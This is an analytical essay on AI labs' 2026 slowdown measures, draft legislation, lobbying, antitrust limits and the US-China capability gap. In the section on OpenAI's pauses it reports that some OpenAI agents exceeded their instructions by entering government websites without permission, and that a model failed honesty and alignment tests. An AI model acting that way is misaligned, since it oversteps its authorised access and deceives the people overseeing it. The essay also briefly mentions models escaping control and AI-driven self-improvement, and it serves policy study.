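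The delay may do little to slow AI itself, because Anthropic's researchers kept working and could still test ideas and improve existing models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considered that figure slightly too low, and it depends on a model with wide uncertainty. But METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also suggests that the effect is small. Even if the company had stopped all work for six weeks of the year, it would have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks, at double speed, as it used to make in 92.

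In a LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader questioned whether the delay was real, asking if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a delay so publicly would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. An outsider would need to see Anthropic's schedule from before the announcement to settle the question, and the evaluators embedded at the company could ask for it.

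The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's shareholders. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45. Investors may have been reacting to other news, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost shareholders nothing.

### A two-week wait before a model helps build the next

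Amodei also announced an experiment aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei saw this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

A fixed wait before using each new model slows progress more as AI research gets faster. Suppose each new model takes 60 days to build with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 74 days, which slows progress by about a fifth. If better models later cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

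Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. That is several times the delay he expected from postponing pretraining. However, Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and it decides which models advance the frontier.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring, 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. The company seems to have had over 5,000 employees in July, based on a rough estimate that the 533 who signed the employees' statement made up 9.8% of its staff. So the move affects perhaps 2% of the workforce, but a larger share of the people who make models more capable. Anthropic could move them back, but it would not recover the capability research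 they would have done in the meantime.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. This reduces its sales more directly than a delay in training does, but the company can still use the new models internally.

### Five principles for a law

The rest of the November essay was about legislation. Amodei wanted an American law to include five things:

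1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
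5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or selling it. This would close the gap in Hassabis's proposal, which provided for testing only shortly before release. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the new law, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas.

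The fourth principle, which would legally require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, would have a much larger effect than Anthropic's own experiment. Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has so far accepted less than a quarter of that wait itself. It can argue that it could not safely wait longer unless its competitors had to wait too.

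Unlike a voluntary delay, a law of this kind would bind Anthropic. Asking for one may also have become a little riskier, and so mean more, because Congress might now pass it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, would take control of both houses in January.

### OpenAI pauses after accidents

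OpenAI's delays mostly followed trouble with its own models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that it did so after finding security risks in its next model, Astra. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company considered the model better than Anthropic's most advanced models and a meaningful approximation of AGI.

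Later that month OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It again paused training of its most advanced models until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty.

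On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.1's successor. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so its customers probably waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, but got a newer model.

These delays show that a failed test can stop a launch at OpenAI, even though its leaders also wanted to win. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would delay a model that worked well, because any company has commercial reasons to hold back a product that deceives its users or breaks into government websites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) at the start of September that the industry's temporary slowdowns were "a good first step", but that the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions".

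OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. In an interview published on 12 September, Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because, given everything happening with safety, this was "an ill-advised moment". But *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) notes that *The New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027. Markets were volatile, and shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped and then fallen sharply after it raised $85 billion. OpenAI may therefore have dropped its plans for a 2026 listing before Altman cited safety as the reason.

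| Step | Likely cost | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Up to six weeks of its lead, though Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days | It can resume when it chooses, but cannot recover the time |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research | About two weeks, if it keeps this up | Yes, at any time |
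| Anthropic moves more than 100 employees | Their work on capabilities | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Two weeks of training | The pause has ended |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Some weeks of sales from an upgrade | A successor has replaced it |
| OpenAI postpones its listing | Possibly nothing | Yes, in 2027 |

### What OpenAI told lawmakers

OpenAI's record with lawmakers fits its appeals less well. In June 2023, a month after the company proposed an international agency for superintelligence, *Time* published documents showing it had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not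 treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. In May 2023, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European market if it could not comply with the law, though he withdrew the threat within days.

OpenAI could fairly answer that it wanted heavy oversight only for future systems much more powerful than GPT-3, and its 2023 proposal did exempt projects below a threshold. But for a while OpenAI became less willing to accept regulation as its models improved, which is the opposite of what one would expect if that were its position.

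In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and revoke the license if necessary. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. American and Chinese models were both far more capable by then. China's progress may explain part of the change in his position, as DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had alarmed Washington.

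In March 2025, OpenAI advised the White House to override state AI laws, arguing that hundreds of separate state bills could slow American companies down and weaken their lead over China. Google also asked that month for federal rules to replace the states'. In 2026, OpenAI cited China again, this time as a reason to seek an international body.

OpenAI continued lobbying after it began calling for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards no government had yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents, but this answer did not address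 the audits. Later in September, OpenAI agreed to outside auditors in the White House accord, which has no legal force. Its conduct so far suggests that it will accept checks it can design itself or withdraw from.

### Money for candidates

Bores has a personal stake in the dispute. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million. It opposes strict state AI laws and supports a single national policy. That November it chose Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress, as its first target. Meta set up separate funds in 2025 and committed tens of millions of dollars to state elections.

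Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI can say that the fund does not speak for the company. But he is OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord on its behalf, and joined Altman in November 2026 in asking companies to limit how smart their systems become. A legislator deciding whether to vote for such a limit might reasonably consider which candidates his money had opposed.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The gift is at least consistent with the company's requests, since some of those candidates would regulate it. It also earns Anthropic goodwill from future lawmakers. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation, started with about five times as much.

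### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

The best evidence against Anthropic is a draft federal bill that it circulated privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was last edited on 29 September. That was 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first need a federal court order, which could last 45 days.

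Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found further obstacles. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The draft required it to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of allowing the model. Evaluators would not need a license, and AI companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

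The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's, and prevent state courts from suspending a model on the grounds that it might cause a catastrophe. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model. The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set its own safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Amodei had himself described political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*.

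Some of these provisions are defensible. A president who could easily block models could use that power to punish a company he disliked, and Hashim accepted that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. Courts would check that power. Hashim also praised the draft's rules on security and its ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research. But the bill's protections for developers were much more detailed than those for the public, even though the bill was about catastrophic risk.

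Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had been promoting for months into legal form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted him as saying that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Cimino also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise it.

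Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. Either Anthropic changed its position because of the criticism, or its lobbyists had been working from an older position than its chief executive's. Either way, the public learned what Anthropic had been asking for only because someone leaked it.

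### Going public

Anthropic needs a lot of money to stay among the leaders. In July 2025, *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from Gulf states because it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their money, even though this would probably enrich dictators. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation and dropped its promise to pause alone.

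Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that Altman had put the ball "squarely" in Amodei's court by postponing OpenAI's listing. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing on 19 November, less than ten weeks after Amodei, its chief executive, had called for a slowdown. Karpf had objected in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", noting that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion.

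A long slowdown would disappoint investors and reduce the wealth of employees who own shares, including those who would have to recommend the slowdown. Ma reported that Altman defended OpenAI's complicated structure, part nonprofit and part business, by saying the company may need to put its mission ahead of its shareholders.

The listing does favor restraint in some ways. A company with $81 billion in new money can afford to wait longer than one that is running out of money. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profits. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, so announcing a fake delay is riskier for Anthropic now than it would have been a year ago.

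### Regulatory capture, publicity and self-appointed authority

In regulatory capture, an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. Karpf argued that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which wanted the government to make its rivals carry out the tests and audits it already did itself. He believed that Amodei was sincerely worried, but thought the company would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. The October draft supports his view.

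Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that the money to match Anthropic's pay would have to come from people invested in the company. He compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 review, which addresses his concern about funding but not about future jobs.

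Some of Anthropic's requests would be unusual for a company trying to capture its regulator. It recommended a compute threshold that it expected to affect its own models more than most rivals'. Its draft bill contained a $500 million revenue test, which would presumably exempt most start-ups. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A 60-day wait before a company could use its best model for research would hurt the company with the best model, and Anthropic hopes to be that company.

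In October 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics also say the warnings serve as publicity, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. They could cite what OpenAI did in the first days of September. It released Astra, said it had reached its goal of an automated AI research intern, and announced that a stronger model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. In the same week its chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

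Publicity is a poor explanation for what some employees said that week. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. A company would be unlikely to choose that message to promote itself. The Hugging Face break-in was also a real event, regardless of whether OpenAI benefited from the attention.

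Other critics object to the company's authority, whatever its motives. Karpf asked why the AI industry should decide how to regulate itself. Terry (2026), writing from the conservative side, complained in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had "once again" asked Washington to impose his own regulations on every frontier developer. Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf, because its proposal would give the government the power to block models and let states go further than Congress. But Amodei chose the five principles, and he had a larger audience for them than almost any legislator would.

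The harshest criticism came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the group published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause alone. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

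The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all sign for the same reason. The central accusation does not depend on Anthropic's motives, because a company can sincerely fear self-improving AI and still bring it closer. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that AI might be able to build its own successors without human help as early as 2027.

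### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei replies to such criticism that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by competing in it. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can put similar pressure on them. He denied that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

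Amodei admitted that this strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. He claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of the first version of Claude, which the company held back for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

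There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies on dangerous capabilities within months of Anthropic's first such policy in 2023, and Altman adopted the idea of embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's essay. But Anthropic's example can also weaken rivals' commitments. When it stopped promising to pause alone, it made it easier for other companies to refuse to make that promise.

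Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic is racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thought this was a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices were far from adequate. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still get others to improve their practices, though Amodei added that its influence is weaker. Neither of them has measured this influence, so it is hard to know how much safety the world would lose if Anthropic stopped trying to be first.

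### What would tell the explanations apart

Most of the evidence so far doesn't show whether a company wants restraint but fears losing to competitors, or only wants to look restrained while it wins. A few upcoming decisions should make one explanation more likely.

Anthropic must decide in January whether to resume pretraining. If it publishes the security and alignment standards it was waiting for, and evaluators confirm that it met them, the delay will have been tied to safety. If it resumes on schedule without explaining what changed, it will be hard to rule out that it paused for six weeks simply because the timing was convenient. The evaluators could also report whether researchers used new models during the 14-day wait, and whether Anthropic kept the rule after a rival overtook it.

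Amodei's essay and the October draft differ on state laws and on who can block a model, so the revised bill that Anthropic's lobbyists bring to the new Congress will also show which version the company supports. OpenAI faces a comparable choice about whether to support mandatory audits in the states where it has opposed them. Brockman's next political donation would also be informative.

The strongest evidence would be a company delaying a model when it had no other reason to, even though the model had passed its tests, customers were waiting, and a rival was about to release a better one. So far, OpenAI has delayed models after accidents and failed tests, and Anthropic has delayed its next model while OpenAI was having its own problems.

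## Must restraint at home wait for an agreement abroad?

American companies would have good reason to wait for a treaty if even a short slowdown put China ahead. Amodei holds a milder version of this view, that companies in democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. How much they can slow down without an agreement with China therefore depends on how large the lead is and how quickly Chinese companies would close it.

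### How large is the American lead?

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China in months. They give models from both countries the same tests, combine the results into one score, and work out how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese score. In April 2026, the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. According to The Decoder, the tests covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had described its model as roughly equal to the American models of the time, but it came close only in mathematics.

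Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. By June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. That comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

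Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, made it much harder to agree on the size of America's lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up.

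But the American and British testing offices found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for those models. In 41 tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best American models did so in about 20.

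Both results can be right, because a developer can catch up in one skill but not another. Hacking and AI research matter more for a slowdown than web design does, because those skills could threaten another country or speed up the race.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models kept changing in the autumn. In October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that a newer Moonshot model was only three points behind the best American one on a widely used index. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

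The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses a figure of about eight months for the American lead over China in a 2026 report on preparing for automated AI research. Seven or eight months is a reasonable central estimate, though the gap could be four months in some skills and more than eight in others. These comparisons rely mainly on released models, so the real lead is bigger if American companies keep stronger models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do.

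### How long would the lead last?

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, while Chinese companies continue at the Americans' former speed. The Chinese companies catch up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. An eight-month lead lasts eight months if the Americans stop completely, 16 if they work at half speed and 32 at three-quarter speed.

The total delay is no longer than the Americans' lead, however gradually they slow down. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, and an eight-month lead would cover two-thirds of the first year.

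This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would advance just as fast whatever American companies did. Some Chinese companies rely partly on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. If the stronger model improves more slowly, developers who distill it gain less. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that American companies might therefore slow frontier development everywhere on their own and still keep their lead. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

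If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, then when the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese slow to three-quarter speed. The gap closes by only a quarter of a month each month, so a six-month American lead lasts 24 months, instead of the 12 it would last if Chinese progress were independent. The total delay also doubles, from six months to 12.

The effect would probably start small, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale until they had nearly matched them. After that, they would have to find the next improvements themselves.

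Self-improvement could change the result in either direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If American companies have doubled their speed and Chinese companies have not, the Americans could give up all the extra speed without losing any of their lead. But if Chinese companies have also doubled their speed, they would close the same gap in half the time.

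The table shows how long a lead would last if it had taken six months to build at the old speed. In the last two rows, "half speed" and "three-quarter speed" are fractions of the new, doubled American speed.

| Assumption | Americans stop | Americans go at half speed | Americans go at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides move at the old speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| The same, but half of Chinese progress depends on American progress | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
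| AI has doubled American speed only | 6 months | The lead holds | The lead grows |
| AI has doubled both sides' speed | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. METR studied only one company, and IFP noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Chinese developers also use AI in their research. Still, the last two rows suggest that a slowdown sets American companies back least if it happens before their rivals get the same boost from AI, which is a reason not to spend years waiting for a treaty.

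Self-improvement can also widen a small lead. If both countries double their speed of progress at the same level of capability, but China reaches that level six months later, it stays six months behind. The Americans now make twice as much progress in those six months, so the gap between the two countries' best models doubles. A leader that fears losing such an advantage will be more reluctant to slow down, even when its lead is large enough to allow it.

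### What can American companies agree among themselves?

For any one American company, the closest competitors are American. Amodei has said that developers in the United States are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of China. It could delay for two months on its own before that rival caught up, but if all the American companies delayed together, they could wait eight months before China caught up. So for the first several months of delay, the main obstacle is competition among American companies.

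Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering its benefits. Executives can go to prison for the worst offenses, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists several ways AI companies could work together, including testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. He examines antitrust concerns, including restricting output, and argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew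 their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument to defend a joint slowdown. An agreement to delay a technology can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

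Even a conditional pledge carries some antitrust risk. In 2006, the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, which had told investors that it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. A promise to slow AI research for safety is very different, but the case gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

| Step | Do companies have to agree with each other? | Antitrust risk |
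|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | No | Very low |
| Companies test each other's models or share accident reports | Yes | Low, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Companies set common safety standards | Yes | Moderate, especially if the standards shut out smaller rivals |
| Companies agree to slow research or delay releases | Yes | High without government support |
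| Companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Yes | Low, since the law protects joint lobbying |
| Companies obey a speed limit set by Congress | No | Very low |

Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, while Amodei wrote that some useful coordination would need government support. Both were right, because they were talking about different steps. OpenAI can delay its own models now, and it tested models with Anthropic in 2025. A shared limit on the speed of research would be legally risky, but it would let all the companies give up more of their lead together.

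Government support doesn't require a new system of regulation. Congress could exempt a specific kind of safety agreement from antitrust law. Or the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take to follow the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. IFP supports a safe harbor for companies that share information about distillation, and wants courts to quickly dismiss lawsuits over that sharing. This would help companies protect their models, but it would not let them agree to slow down.

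Five state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California thought the companies should start without waiting for an international agreement. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, they asked all frontier developers to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. Work would continue until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

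The legislators' request doesn't depend on China. They said the framework should not replace state, federal or international action, but that governments were probably too slow to act first. They did not say how fast companies could go or what would happen to one that cheated. They also did not mention antitrust law, and state legislators cannot simply exempt companies from a federal statute. The White House accord later that month covered safety standards and outside audits, but the companies did not agree to pace their research.

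### Slowing China instead

Amodei prefers to gain time by holding China back. According to iNews24 (2026), he said in December that tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI laboratories could give democracies at least one or two more years to work on safety.

Chips are where American policy has the most influence. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American companies have only about ten times as much available. It blames the gap on legal sales of some powerful chips, smuggling, foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

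IFP thinks closing these gaps could raise America's computing advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to its lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to an estimate from the American industry, which would benefit from stricter enforcement. IFP thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case, but warns that China could erase much of it by stealing a model's weights.

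Extending the lead from eight months to 24 would take at least 16 months, because the lead could grow by only one month each month even if Chinese progress stopped completely and American companies kept racing. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, American companies won't have time to build a long lead before they need to slow down.

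If controls cut Chinese companies to half speed, American companies could immediately slow to half speed too and stay eight months ahead for as long as the controls worked. This would be close to a joint slowdown, except that China would not have agreed to it. But if American companies kept racing, the controls would only increase their lead.

Cracking down on distillation has a less obvious drawback, because it removes one way in which an American slowdown also slows China. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, an eight-month lead allows American companies to delay by a total of 16 months. If a crackdown ends that dependence and adds seven months to the lead, they can delay by 15 months, one month less than before. If Chinese companies depended less on American models to begin with, a crackdown that added the same seven months would let American companies delay for longer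 than they could without it.

### Do controls make a treaty more likely?

There are good arguments on both sides. One argument for extending the American lead is that China may be more willing to negotiate if it is clearly behind and could get chips in return for accepting limits. A bigger gap might also reduce the temptation to race, since Roussel and colleagues found that states are most tempted when they are nearly equal. Anthropic argued that a commanding American lead by 2028 would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race".

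Chinese leaders might respond to a growing American lead in AI by acting before it becomes permanent. Bauschard cited a 2025 report warning that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. He argued that a very large lead could look to China "like a closing window".

Export controls could also make a treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can track chips most easily while a few foreign companies make nearly all of them. If China builds its own supply chain because it can't buy abroad, it may have chips that no foreign agency has counted. For now that supply is small. The Decoder reported an estimate that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026.

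The United States can offer chips as part of a bargain only if it is willing to relax its export controls when China accepts inspections and limits. In November, Amodei proposed coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the United States never relaxes them, China would be accepting a slower pace without getting the chips it wants. A published schedule that allowed more chips after each verified step would make the controls more useful in negotiations. Giving China this reason to agree would also let it catch up somewhat.

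### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. He writes that China already leads in open models and that its Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months.

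He has a point about open models. Amodei wants models tested before release and someone responsible for withdrawing any that prove dangerous. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and strict rules for American open models could push users towards Chinese ones. However, a limit on training the most advanced systems would not have to stop American companies from publishing weaker models. Companies that did less research could also use the spare chips to serve more customers at home and abroad.

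Leavy's argument about superintelligence is weaker. Any American slowdown helps China by narrowing the gap, but if American companies had an eight-month lead, a two-month delay would still leave them six months ahead. Leavy also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If an American company lost control of such a system, being first would not help the United States. Bauschard noticed the same problem in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool when discussing China.

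A better objection to slowing down now is that American companies can use up their lead only once. If they use it to study the models of 2026, they will have none left when more dangerous ones arrive. Amodei replies that today's models already show many of the failures researchers need to study. Waiting could also leave less time for that work, since the same lead would last half as long if Chinese companies doubled their speed too. But if current models turn out to be a poor guide to later ones, saving some of the lead would have been wiser.

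### What could start before China agrees?

IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown yet, but it wants the government to prepare by setting risk thresholds. A company that crossed one would move people and chips from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. IFP says AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this kind of pacing. That makes the idea easier to accept in Washington, but it also means "pacing" might involve no slowdown compared with the present.

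Much of the preparation would be useful with or without a treaty. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about what Anthropic was expected to earn in half a day in 2026. It also proposes a joint project between government and industry to develop ways to check how companies use their chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on this. One proposal is a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI workloads, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. A fully verifiable data center would then show whether the methods worked at a realistic scale.

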